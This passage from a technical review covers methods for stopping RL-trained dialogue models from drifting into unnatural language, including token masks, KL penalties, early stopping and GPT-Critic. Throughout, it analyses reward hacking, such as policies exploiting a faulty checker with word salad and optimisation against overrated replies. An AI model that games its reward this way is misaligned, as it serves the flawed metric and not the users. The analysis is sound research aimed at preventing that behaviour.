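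Offline RL shows the same pattern. Lubis and colleagues trained a latent-action system on recorded conversations, using a critic's estimate as the objective. To keep the policy near familiar codes, they penalised it for moving away from the code of the clerk's actual reply. To keep the critic's estimates conservative, they made several with random parts of its network switched off and used the lowest for training. Averaged over five runs, Success rose from 51.95 to 67.54 while BLEU fell from 0.17 to 0.14. With a simulated user, the share of bookings the system completed rose from 19% to 37%.

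The system improved at the task, and its BLEU fell less than that of an earlier latent-action system from the same group, which used the policy gradient and ended at 0.12. But BLEU still fell, even though the policy did not choose the words directly. Restricting the policy's choices changes how the reward can affect the language, but the reward can still favour codes that produce worse sentences.

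### Choosing among finished sentences

A system can avoid that problem by choosing among sentences that already exist. Cho and colleagues' critic picked the best of several generated replies in this way, and *GPT-Critic* also starts from sampled candidates. Cohen and colleagues used candidates from other sources in the Google Assistant, for conversations about animals:

1. Several programs called content providers suggest sentences. Some fill in templates, and others quote a source word for word.
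2. A critic scores up to 30 suggestions, given the conversation and any sentences already chosen for this reply.
3. The system adds the sentence with the highest score and asks the providers for new suggestions.
4. When the reply is complete, a separate model joins the sentences, for instance by replacing a repeated "male lions" with "they".

With 30 suggestions at each of four steps, there are 810,000 possible replies, but the critic scores only 120 sentences to build one. RL cannot teach this system to write gibberish, because every sentence comes from a template or a published source.

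The critic learned offline from about 20,000 conversations between the system and a dozen paid raters, who gave each sentence a score from −3 to 7. It estimates the total of a sentence's rating and the later ones, so it can favour a question that leads to higher ratings later in the conversation. An ordinary supervised model picks the sentence that would get the best rating now.

In December 2021 and January 2022, Google compared eight versions of the critic with a supervised model on randomly chosen users of the Assistant. The best version changed the main measures as follows:

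| Measure | Change from the supervised model |
|---|---|
| Length of conversation | +30% |
| Cooperative answers to the system's questions | +8% |
| Uncooperative answers | +112% |
| Explicit thanks or praise | +32% |
| Explicit complaints, such as "shut up" | −18% |

Uncooperative answers more than doubled, partly because the system took more risks, ending 20% more of its turns with a question. Many users turned down its suggestions but kept talking about animals. Cohen and colleagues see this as a sensible way to find out what a user wants, and the rise in praise and fall in complaints support that view.

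This experiment is especially valuable because few other results in this field come from ordinary users. The version that did best with users had the lowest average score of all the systems in the paid raters' test, 5.17. A developer who relied on the raters would have released the version with the highest average, 6.53, which barely changed the length of live conversations and increased complaints by 27%. The raters' scores varied widely, so this reversal may be partly chance.

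Longer conversations are a reasonable goal for chat about animals but not for a hotel booking, where the user wants to finish quickly. To handle bookings, the same architecture would need a different reward and providers that could suggest every sentence the task might require.

### Masking unlikely tokens

The mildest restriction lets the model write its own sentences but removes unlikely tokens at each step. Martin and colleagues used GPT-2 to rule out words in this way for a model with no language training. They also ran a simpler test with computer-generated pictures and a vocabulary of 86 words. In that test, 17% of the agent's questions led to the right answer with RL alone. Adding a KL penalty towards a language model did not help, giving 14 to 17%. Masking raised the figure to 48% with a general language model and to 56% with one trained on questions for this task. Both results were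 higher than the 44% for an agent that had imitated template questions from the dataset before RL.

A mask stops an untrained agent from trying bad words, while a penalty only lowers its reward for trying them. But the masked agents also became extremely repetitive. When they wrote ten questions for the same picture and answer, the questions had an average overlap of 0.95, where 1 means complete overlap, compared with 0.46 for the agent that had first learned by imitation.

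Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, adapted masking to pretrained models. They suspected that the size of the vocabulary was a main reason why RL on language models was unstable. Their method, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the current policy to serve as the mask.
2. At each step of a reply, list the tokens in order of their probability under the copy, and keep the smallest set whose total exceeds a threshold $p$, such as 0.9.
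3. Set the probability of every other token to zero, and let the current policy choose from those that remain.
4. Score the finished text, and subtract a KL penalty for departing from the original model.
5. Update the policy with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can go.
6. After a set number of updates, replace the copy with the latest policy.

Suppose the assistant has written "Do you need", and the copy gives "parking" a probability of 0.50, "breakfast" 0.30, "a" 0.12 and everything else 0.08 in total. The first three add up to 0.92, so the mask keeps them and removes the rest. The policy can still make "breakfast" more likely than "parking", but it can't produce "Do you need seven".

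The effect of a 0.9 threshold builds up over a reply. If the mask removed 10% of the probability at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the replies the model would otherwise have written would still be possible. In practice, the mask removes less at steps where one token is nearly certain.

#### The sentiment experiment

Ramamurthy and colleagues tested NLPO on six writing tasks, none of them dialogue. In the one they examined most closely, a small GPT-2 model read the beginning of a film review and had to continue it as positively as possible. A classifier supplied the reward, between 0 and 1, and perplexity under GPT-2 measured how natural the text was:

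| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.605 | 33.5 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.859 | 37.6 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.853 | 36.8 |

With the penalty, the mask improved both scores a little. Without the penalty, the mask made almost no difference, and both methods got far more reward than with it, which Ramamurthy and colleagues regard as reward hacking. The mask offers so little protection by itself because it is based on copies of the policy made during training. Once RL has made a strange word fairly common, the next copy permits it.

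Supervised fine-tuning on real reviews also raised perplexity, to 35.5, so a perplexity of 36.8 does not by itself indicate bad English. The discount affected perplexity more than the mask did. When the researchers set the discount to 1, so that the first token of a text received as much credit as the last, NLPO's perplexity rose to 43.7.

A mask can also be too strict. With the KL penalty, the sentiment score fell to 0.588 at a threshold of 0.5 and to 0.579 at 0.1, both below plain PPO's score. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that when the starting model can hardly do a task, the mask removes the wrong tokens, because the model has not yet learned which words the task requires. They recommend fine-tuning such a model on examples first.

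### What exclusion costs

All these methods prevent a policy from learning the replies they exclude, which is a common objection to them. How much this matters depends on whether the excluded reply was valuable and whether training would otherwise have found it. For example, a mask does no harm by ruling out "Parking the of seven cheap is".

The rare question that asks for the area, price, dates and parking together is a harder case, because it would shorten the booking. Each restriction affects it differently:

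- **Dialogue acts** allow the question only if the designer lets one reply combine four requests. In the example with a limit of three, it is impossible.
- **Latent actions** allow it only if the frozen generator can write it. Clerks who almost never ask four things at once give the generator little practice.
- **Phrases** may allow it even if no clerk ever wrote it, because the policy can put "what area" and "what day" in the same reply.
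- **Token masks** may remove it at a single step. If the model follows "Which part of town" with a question mark 95% of the time and a comma 5% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 removes the comma, and the rest of the question goes with it.

NLPO's mask changes during training, so the comma can become available again. But the policy never samples the comma while it is masked, so it receives no reward for using it. The comma can return only if training on other replies happens to make it more probable.

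Unrestricted training would probably not have found the question either, because five samples per context almost never include it. The objection is stronger when training uses thousands of samples or gives partial credit that can lead the policy to the better question step by step.

Restricting the choices can even make a good but improbable reply easy to discover, if the list is written by someone who understands the task. For example, if a developer thinks of the four-part question and adds it to a list of 30 candidates, a policy that tries candidates at random will pick it at least once in five draws about 16% of the time. But this works only for replies that somebody thought of.

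### Restriction and stronger models

Most of these experiments used small networks that had learned English from a few thousand conversations. Restricting their actions helped partly because their English was fragile. Current models probably need much less restriction because pretraining has in effect already narrowed their choices, as Ahmadian and colleagues' measurements suggest.

A better generator may also help more than a better choice of actions. Lubis and colleagues paid users to hold 400 conversations with each of several systems. AuGPT, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on booking dialogues without any RL, satisfied 90.75% of them, while the two latent-action systems satisfied about 63%. The order had been reversed on the standard recorded test, where one of the latent-action systems scored 94.8 on Success and AuGPT scored 67.2.

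This comparison does not isolate the effect of restriction, because AuGPT had learned from far more text and the latent-action systems relied on a separate program to track the user's requests. That program was completely right only about half the time. But the comparison shows that the gains from a latent action space were small beside those from pretraining, and GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. Freezing a small generator today would mean giving up most of what makes a current assistant good. A fairer test would train one current model twice with the same reward, once with free wording and once with a policy that selects a code or a candidate for the model to use.

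Masking improbable tokens helps prevent word salad, but it may not prevent the kinds of drift people now complain about, such as overusing "goblin", writing dense strings of nouns and leaving out function words. These habits use ordinary English tokens, which can easily be probable enough to pass a mask. A latent policy could also learn to prefer codes that lead to them. Choosing among sentences that people wrote would keep these habits out, but it would give up most of a language model's flexibility.

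A fixed list of replies still makes sense where a wrong reply would be expensive, however capable the model is. For example, a hotel may want its assistant to offer refunds only in wording that a manager has approved. The assistant can then choose from the approved sentences when a user asks for a refund, and word its other replies freely.

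## Penalising distance from a reference model

A mask or a list of approved sentences takes replies away from the policy. A more common safeguard leaves every reply available and charges for departures from a reference model. The objective becomes the expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

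The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. Writing out the divergence shows how the charge applies to a single reply $y$, which in effect earns

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)}$$

The penalty on a reply is zero when the policy and the reference model are equally likely to produce it, and it grows as the policy becomes more likely than the reference model to do so. The training program computes the penalty from the probabilities that the two models give each sampled reply, so it has to run the frozen reference model alongside the policy.

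### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. Leaving out the conversation $h$ and gathering both terms into one logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the last term of $J$ depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It takes the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

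In the earlier example, reply A offers a room, B books it, and C is a word salad to which a faulty checker gives full marks. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The last column below counts C as worth nothing, as it would be to the user:

| | A | B | C | Average reward | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| β = 1 | 53% | 47% | 0.1% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
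| β = 0.1 | 7% | 91% | 2% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.02 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A high price leaves the assistant almost unchanged, and a low one hands the conversation to the word salad. The reward gives no warning of this, because it keeps rising as $\beta$ falls. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the point at which two replies become equally likely. For B and C it is

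$$\beta = \frac{r_C - r_B}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(B) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(C)} = \frac{0.2}{\log 399} \approx 0.033$$

So the penalty discourages an odd reply but does not forbid it, and a large enough reward always outweighs the penalty. Many training runs use a very small penalty coefficient $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. With that setting, C's reward advantage of 0.2 over B multiplies its probability relative to B by $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$, at the optimum. The optimal model would strongly favour C over B even if the reference model almost never wrote C. Training rarely gets near such an optimum, since it cannot reinforce a reply that it never samples. When a model's language stays natural through a run with so small a penalty, the penalty probably contributed little to that result.

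### Reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a belief held before considering the task about what people say. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief. They prove this for $\beta = 1$, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof for any $\beta$.

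The best policy in the table is the one that results when the reference model drafts replies and an imaginary inspector approves or rejects each one. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the policy unchanged, because $Z$ absorbs the shift, and turns each factor into a number that can serve as the probability of approval. With $\beta = 0.1$, the inspector approves A 0.7% of the time, B 13.5% of the time and C always. The reference model keeps drafting until a reply is approved, which takes 17 drafts on average. The approved replies are 7% A, 91% B and 2% C, exactly as in the table. C remains rare, even though it is always approved, because the reference model hardly ever drafts it.

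Without the prior, the best policy would always write the reply with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. They also note that methods which minimise a divergence without RL work well, whereas RL without a penalty degenerates, and conclude that the divergence explains why RL with a penalty succeeds. That conclusion is too strong, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained without any penalty and their models stayed close to where they began. Training without a penalty therefore doesn't always produce a degenerate model, even though the optimal policy is degenerate.

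The Bayesian reading is more useful for diagnosis because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. An assistant that writes word salad at $\beta = 0.02$ has reached its target, and a better training algorithm would only get it there sooner. Its developer needs to change the reward, the reference model or $\beta$. The theory offers little help in setting $\beta$, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

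### A test in open-ended chat

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tried the penalty on chatbots with no task to complete. They put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies over several months. They then trained new models offline on this fixed set. Few users bothered to vote on replies, so the reward came mostly from how people reacted:

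| Signal | How the researchers measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Half a point each for a question word and a question mark in the bot's reply | 0.157 |
| Laughter | Number of times the user typed "ha" | 0.153 |
| Words elicited | Length of the user's answer | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | Mood of the user's answer, judged by a model that predicts emojis | 0.142 |
| Improving sentiment | Whether the user's best mood came after the worst | 0.142 |
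| Similarity | Closeness in meaning between the user's message and the reply | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, with more credit for later replies | 0.120 |

The policy chose one token at a time from a vocabulary of 20,000, guided by a critic. The penalty kept the policy close to a model pretrained on human conversations, and so away from unfamiliar replies, whose value an offline critic tends to overestimate. The researchers halved the reward and subtracted the full divergence, which is equivalent to setting $\beta = 2$.

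Ninety people recruited online chatted with the bots and rated them on seven-point scales:

| Method | Quality | Fluency | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 1.87 | 2.36 | 1.91 |
| Critic picks from tokens that the pretrained model samples | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| Critic with KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 2.38 |
| The same, with a softer estimate of future reward | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.31 |

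Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn and always reached the 30-token limit, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Sampling tokens from the pretrained model did not help, because the critic choosing among them no longer reflected ordinary language. With the penalty, the English was plausible. Among the bots trained on a single signal, the one rewarded for questions had the highest fluency score, 4.31, even though that signal was the easiest to exploit.

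All the ratings are low, as one would expect of small networks from 2019. The penalty prevented most of the damage that RL could do but, according to a footnote, the penalised bots got no better ratings for quality than the pretrained model, even though they drew more of the rewarded reactions from users.

The penalised bots also became polite, cheerful and supportive, answering a casual greeting with lines such as "i'm so happy that you're not alone". The penalty for such changes is small because the phrases are already common. If an assistant opens 20% of its replies with "Great choice!" and training raises this to 90%, the divergence is 1.15. Raising the word salad from 0.1% to 90% gives a divergence of 5.89. A penalty strong enough to suppress gibberish may therefore do little about verbal tics. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty, the KL term likewise slowed the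 shift towards shorter phrasing but did not stop it.

### What each direction tolerates

All these calculations put the policy first in the divergence. Some methods put the reference model first, which changes what the penalty tolerates. Here are two ways in which the hotel assistant could go wrong:

| Policy | Policy first | Reference first |
|---|---|---|
| Writes C half the time, otherwise like the reference model | 2.76 | 0.69 |
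| Writes A and C once in a thousand replies each, otherwise B | 0.91 | 3.47 |

The KL divergence penalises gibberish most heavily when the policy is its first argument, and lost variety most heavily when the reference model is. The second version averages over replies that the reference model would write. C is hardly ever among them, so this version penalises C only indirectly, through the probability that C takes from the other replies.

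The best policy has a different form too. GX-Chen and colleagues derive it for the reference-first penalty:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, this gives A 12%, B 20% and C 68%, whereas the usual penalty held C to 2%. Raising $\beta$ makes C less likely but also makes A more likely, and no value of $\beta$ lifts B above about 60%.

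The policy-first direction is therefore the better default for keeping language natural. It is also convenient to estimate during training, using the policy's own samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that it did better in a test of mathematical reasoning, and suggests that the other direction kept the model's choices more varied than the task needed. The two directions are easy to confuse in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty may have accidentally pushed in the reference-first direction.

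### When the reference model is wrong

A reference model only approximates human language, and it is least accurate for rare replies, because the training data contain few of them. In the example, the reference model gives C a probability of 0.001. If real clerks would write C once in a billion replies, that probability is a million times too high. An accurate reference model would keep C below one reply in 10,000 even at $\beta = 0.02$, but with this error C makes up 98% of replies.

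More data may fix this only slowly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses an idealised imitator that learns by Bayes' rule from human actions. When something simple but unprecedented happens, the imitator can barely predict what a person would do, so a simple reward-seeking strategy diverges little from it. The divergence a developer can safely allow grows extremely slowly with training. A hotel assistant can create such situations itself by repeating a sentence. After three copies, the reference model assigns a high probability to a fourth, so the penalty for repetition almost disappears.

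A milder problem is that the penalty helps preserve the reference model's own habits, such as any overuse of "palpable". A developer can reduce the problem by fine-tuning the reference model on replies from human clerks before RL begins.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure could easily make matters worse. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability has moved, regardless of where it went. An allowance of 5% would let training move five percentage points from A to C, even if the reference model were a perfect copy of a clerk. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues for the KL divergence for this reason, and because it ensures that any reply that is impossible under the reference model stays impossible. But language models give every token some probability, so no reply is strictly impossible for them.

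### Extreme errors in the reward

A learned reward is the true value of a reply plus an error. The errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, a policy can reach any average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference model and being no more useful than it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

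A policy can raise its average reward with little divergence by very occasionally writing replies that are vastly overrated. Suppose the chance that a reply is overrated by more than $t$ is $1/t^3$. One reply in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000. A policy that writes such replies once in a thousand attempts gains at least about 1 in average reward, for a divergence of only 0.013. If it instead writes replies overrated by more than a million, once in a million attempts, the same gain requires a divergence of only 0.00003. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ rather than $1/t^3$, the gain would require a divergence of about 1 in both cases.

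Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering $\beta$ raises the true value of replies without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

They then used two openly available reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens each. One of the models, Starling 7B, also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for overrated token sequences also found little to exploit. A model that wrote the best sequence 1% of the time would have had a divergence of about 13 and an average reward only about 0.02 higher.

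So the theorem describes a danger that these reward models do not seem to pose. It also shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more often reach other policies. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a completed booking and 0 otherwise, rules the problem out. But the comforting theorem is just as hard to apply, because it assumes that errors are independent of quality, and real errors probably are not. The faulty checker's error falls on exactly the worthless reply, and C came to dominate the assistant's replies even though the reward never exceeded 1.

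### Collapse onto a few replies

Korbak and colleagues presented the penalty as the solution to a policy that writes one reply over and over. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, under common settings, the penalised optimum is also close to a single reply. If two replies earn different rewards, a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies the effect of that difference on their probabilities. If they earn equal rewards, their probabilities keep the ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$, so a good reply that starts out rare stays rare.

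They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the runs ended up writing only one of the answers, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The formula cannot fully explain this, because it preserves the original model's ratio between the two answers and would not lead different runs to different answers. Chance during sampling must have contributed.

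*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion because the penalised optimum gives every reply some probability. This is true, but the probability can be too small to matter in practice. At $\beta = 0.02$, reply A has a probability of only about eight in a billion.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the reward. Their method counts replies that score above a threshold as good, finds the most probable of them, and gives every other good reply a bonus for being rarer than that one. At the optimum, all the good replies are equally likely. In a test on creative questions with a small chat model, one version of the method gave an average of 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, and also scored higher on a reward model that was not used in training.

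This remedy risks making unnatural wording more common, because it overrides the rule that equally rewarded replies keep their original ratio, which is what keeps such wording rare. With a threshold of 0.8 and $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus would treat the reply that the faulty checker scores highest as good but rare, and B and C would each end up with about 48%. The method therefore suits tasks with a reliable check on quality. A hotel assistant doesn't usually need it, since asking about parking in the same words every time is rarely a problem.

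### Recipes without the penalty

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training on competition mathematics, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. *DAPO* also checks answers with a rule, so it doesn't need the learned reward that the penalty usually guards against.

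The full recipe scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, compared with 30 for ordinary GRPO. The paper attributes parts of this gain to individual changes, such as how training treats overlong answers and which problems it uses, but does not separately test removing the penalty. The gain therefore does not show that the penalty was harmful.

*DAPO* also doesn't measure how the language changed. It mentions that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, and it changed the weighting of tokens so that training would penalise these patterns more. Sullivan and Koller used DAPO for their RL runs, and Llama's and Gemma's reasoning became harder to follow than after fine-tuning. They ran no version with a penalty on distance from the reference model, so the drift could have had other causes.

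Better evidence comes from experiments that changed only the penalty and used text meant for people to read. With the penalty, people picked the right picture more often from the captions in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, and the film reviews generated in Ramamurthy and colleagues' experiment had lower perplexity. The effects are modest but consistent.

*DAPO*'s argument is also weaker for dialogue. A model may have to reason in new ways to solve new problems, but an assistant can learn to ask about parking while still writing ordinary English. A developer who wants both new ways of reasoning and ordinary English could apply the penalty only to the reply, and not to the private reasoning.

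### Stopping early

A simpler way to limit the distance is to stop training before the policy has moved too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the two approaches, using one reward model for training and a second, "gold" one to stand in for true preferences. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given distance from the starting policy, the score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalised runs also had a larger gap between the training reward and the gold score, so the researchers set the penalty to zero in their other RL experiments.

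PPO's limit on each update also slowed the overall drift, even without an explicit penalty. The gold score measures preference, so the result does not show that the language was equally natural in both cases.

In the three-reply example, stopping early works better than a penalty. The exact policy gradient raises the probability of B to 99% long before C overtakes it, whereas no penalty gives B more than 94% at its optimum. The gradient reinforces common replies first, so a run that stops in time makes most of the real improvement before it starts to exploit errors in the reward.

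It is hard to know when to stop training, because the reward keeps rising even after replies start to drift. A developer needs some outside measure, such as regular ratings from people, and has to choose one stopping point for every kind of conversation. Simple bookings may have started to drift while complicated ones are still improving. Jaques and colleagues combined early stopping with a penalty by choosing the best checkpoint from runs that already had one.

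### Mixing in human text

Another option is to keep training on human text during RL, as ordinary language-model training does:

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}[\log \pi(y \mid h)]$$

The second term is also a penalty on distance because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, supervised training minimises the KL divergence with the data as the first argument. Mixing therefore applies the reference-first penalty, up to a constant, with real human replies in place of the reference model.

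Imitation trains the policy directly on human language, so the reference model's errors and habits do not matter. The human examples also keep the policy's replies varied. But imitation puts little penalty on text that people would never write, such as word salad. The same weakness appears when the reference model comes first in the divergence.

The method also needs suitable examples. General web text would preserve the model's English, but it contains few replies to someone who wants a cheap room in the north of Cambridge. Replies from human clerks fit the task better, but they also pull the assistant back towards the clerks' mistakes. Lu and colleagues encountered this trade-off when they varied the weight on imitation in their chain of translators.

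Lazaridou and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between mixed training and the KL penalty. Each method recovered about half of the performance with people that the caption writer had lost through RL. With its machine partner, however, the caption writer did much better under mixed training than under the penalty. It had kept most of its English and still learned a good deal that only its partner understood.

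## Learning from selected sentences

Mixing human text into training counters the reward with imitation, but the reward still reinforces whatever the policy writes. Other methods use the reward only to choose which sentences the model imitates. Every training target is then a sentence that a person or the language model itself wrote, and the update is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### How a critic comes to overrate replies

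Several of these methods respond to a weakness of ordinary offline RL. The usual training target for the critic's estimate of a recorded reply is

$$r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(h_{t+1}, a')\big]$$

The first term comes from the recording, but the second depends on the reply the current policy would generate next. The recording has only one reply at that point, and the policy will usually generate a different one. The second term then depends on the critic's estimate for a reply whose outcome nobody observed.

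Choosing the reply with the highest estimated value favours overestimates, even if the critic's estimates are right on average. If all the replies are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen reply is overrated by about 0.12 on average when there are 5 replies, and by about 0.32 when there are 1,000. The errors also accumulate if the highest of five estimates serves as the target for the previous turn. In a conversation in which the system replies six times, with a discount of 0.9, the critic would overrate the first reply by about 0.43, although a completed booking is worth only 1.

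In practice the errors are largest for unfamiliar replies, where the critic has the least data. Suppose a familiar reply has a true value of 0.8, which the critic estimates accurately, while unfamiliar replies have a true value of 0.3 and the critic's estimates of them have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The critic will score a given unfamiliar reply above the familiar one 16% of the time. A policy that can search through a hundred unfamiliar replies will almost certainly find one that the critic scores higher.

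One remedy is to make the critic pessimistic by keeping the lowest of several estimates, as Lubis and colleagues did. If each reply had five estimates with independent errors of 0.1, the highest-rated of five equally good replies would typically be underrated by about 0.04, instead of overrated by 0.12 with a single estimate. But the estimates come from one network and share many of its errors, so all five, including the lowest, can overrate the same reply.

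### Weighting the recorded replies

Weighted imitation, also called weighted behaviour cloning, avoids unfamiliar replies altogether. The model imitates only the recorded replies, and the reward determines how much each one counts. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[w(h,a)\, \log \pi(a \mid h)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings and $w$ is the weight. With enough data, the model gives each reply a probability proportional to its share of the recordings times its weight. If clerks ask about parking 30% of the time and about breakfast 70% of the time, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, the trained assistant asks about parking 56% of the time.

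The weights can come from a critic or, as in CASPI and the work of Feng and colleagues, directly from a learned reward for each turn. With a weight of $e^{Q/\beta}$, the result has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the human clerks in place of the reference model.

Weighted imitation is probably the safest way to use a reward, but it can only change how much each existing reply counts. If a clerk forgot to give the phone number, it can reduce the influence of that reply but can't show the model what the clerk should have said.

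### GPT-Critic

Jang, Lee and Kim (2022) designed *GPT-Critic* to repair failed conversations instead of discounting them. It builds on UBAR, a booking system that fine-tunes GPT-2 on whole conversations, including the user's constraints and the database results. An action consists of a dialogue act followed by the sentence that expresses it, so a new candidate can change both what the assistant says and how it says it. The method has five steps:

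1. Fine-tune a small version of GPT-2 on the recorded conversations.
2. Train a critic on the same conversations.
3. At each of the assistant's turns, sample five candidate replies from the fine-tuned model and keep the one that the critic rates highest.
4. Replace the recorded reply with the chosen one, and recalculate the reward with the program that checks whether the user's goal has been met.
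5. Fine-tune the pretrained model again, this time on the revised conversations, and return to step 2.

The *GPT-Critic* code numbers its iterations from 0 to 3. The critic reuses the language model's internal layers and adds new output layers for the value. Only the fine-tuning changes the shared layers.

For its training target, the critic uses the next reply that is actually in the corpus:

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(h_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

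During training, the critic therefore never has to estimate the value of a reply that isn't in the corpus. It does have to score new replies in step 3, where choosing the best of five still favours replies that it overestimates. But these overestimates don't become targets for the next critic, which learns from the recalculated rewards.

Sampling also limits how often the critic has to score replies that it cannot judge. If one sample in a thousand is an odd reply of the kind described above, a set of five candidates includes one about 0.5% of the time, and the critic then ranks it highest 16% of the time. An odd reply is therefore selected less than once in a thousand choices, whereas the policy that could search freely almost always produced one.

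#### The improvement theorem

Let $\pi_N$ be the policy that draws $N$ replies from $\pi$ and gives the one with the highest $Q^\pi$. Jang and colleagues prove that, for every history and reply,

$$Q^{\pi_N}(h,a) \ge Q^{\pi}(h,a)$$

The best of several draws is at least as good on average as a single draw. If two replies worth 0.4 and 0.8 are equally likely, one draw averages 0.6 and the best of five averages 0.79. So choosing the best of several replies at one turn and then going back to the old policy can't lower the expected reward. Doing the same at each later turn can't lower it either.

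Over several turns, more candidates can be worse than fewer, contrary to another part of the theorem and to the same claim by Cho and colleagues. The inequality above still holds if the critic is exact and the model learns the chosen replies perfectly.

#### Results

In the results that Feng and colleagues collected for MultiWOZ 2.0, UBAR reached 87.47 on Inform, 74.43 on Success and 17.61 on BLEU. *GPT-Critic* raised these to 90.07, 76.63 and 17.83. The task gains are small, but BLEU did not fall. Prajapat and Toshniwal's method, which reinforced the model's own replies directly, improved on UBAR's Success score by a similar amount but lowered BLEU. The comparison is rough because the two studies report different scores for UBAR itself, but the difference is in the expected direction.

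*GPT-Critic* also outperformed earlier systems on ConvLab, a more realistic test in which a simulated user answers what the assistant really says.

Weighted imitation has nevertheless done better on MultiWOZ. CASPI gained almost eight points of Success over the system it was built on, while *GPT-Critic* gained about two. Feng and colleagues' model, which relies mainly on weighted imitation, also scored higher than *GPT-Critic* for appropriateness and fluency in the human ratings they collected.

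Rewriting replies may still be useful, because the systems differ in other ways. CASPI and Feng's models started from a different pretrained model than *GPT-Critic* did. Feng's were also better at keeping track of what the user had asked for, which would raise their scores regardless of their replies. The gap is more likely due to the reward, since *GPT-Critic* learns from a check on whether the user's goal was met, while the other systems have a learned reward for every turn. If so, identifying which turn deserved credit helped more than having new sentences to choose from.

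### Whether selection prevents drift

*GPT-Critic* describes its method as "essentially free" from the problem of diverging from human language, because it learns from sentences sampled from the pretrained model. This describes a single round well, since a model that imitates its own better replies is unlikely to develop a new way of writing. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained on its own correct answers stayed close to its starting point.

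The protection weakens over several rounds. In the second round, the candidates come from a model that has already learned from selected sentences. If the model reproduces the revised corpus exactly and the ranking stays the same, the best of five from the second model is equivalent to the best of 25 from the first. After three rounds it is equivalent to the best of 125.

The three-reply example shows what this can do. Reply A offers a room, B books it, and C is the word salad to which a faulty checker gives full marks:

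| Rounds of choosing the best of five | A | B | C |
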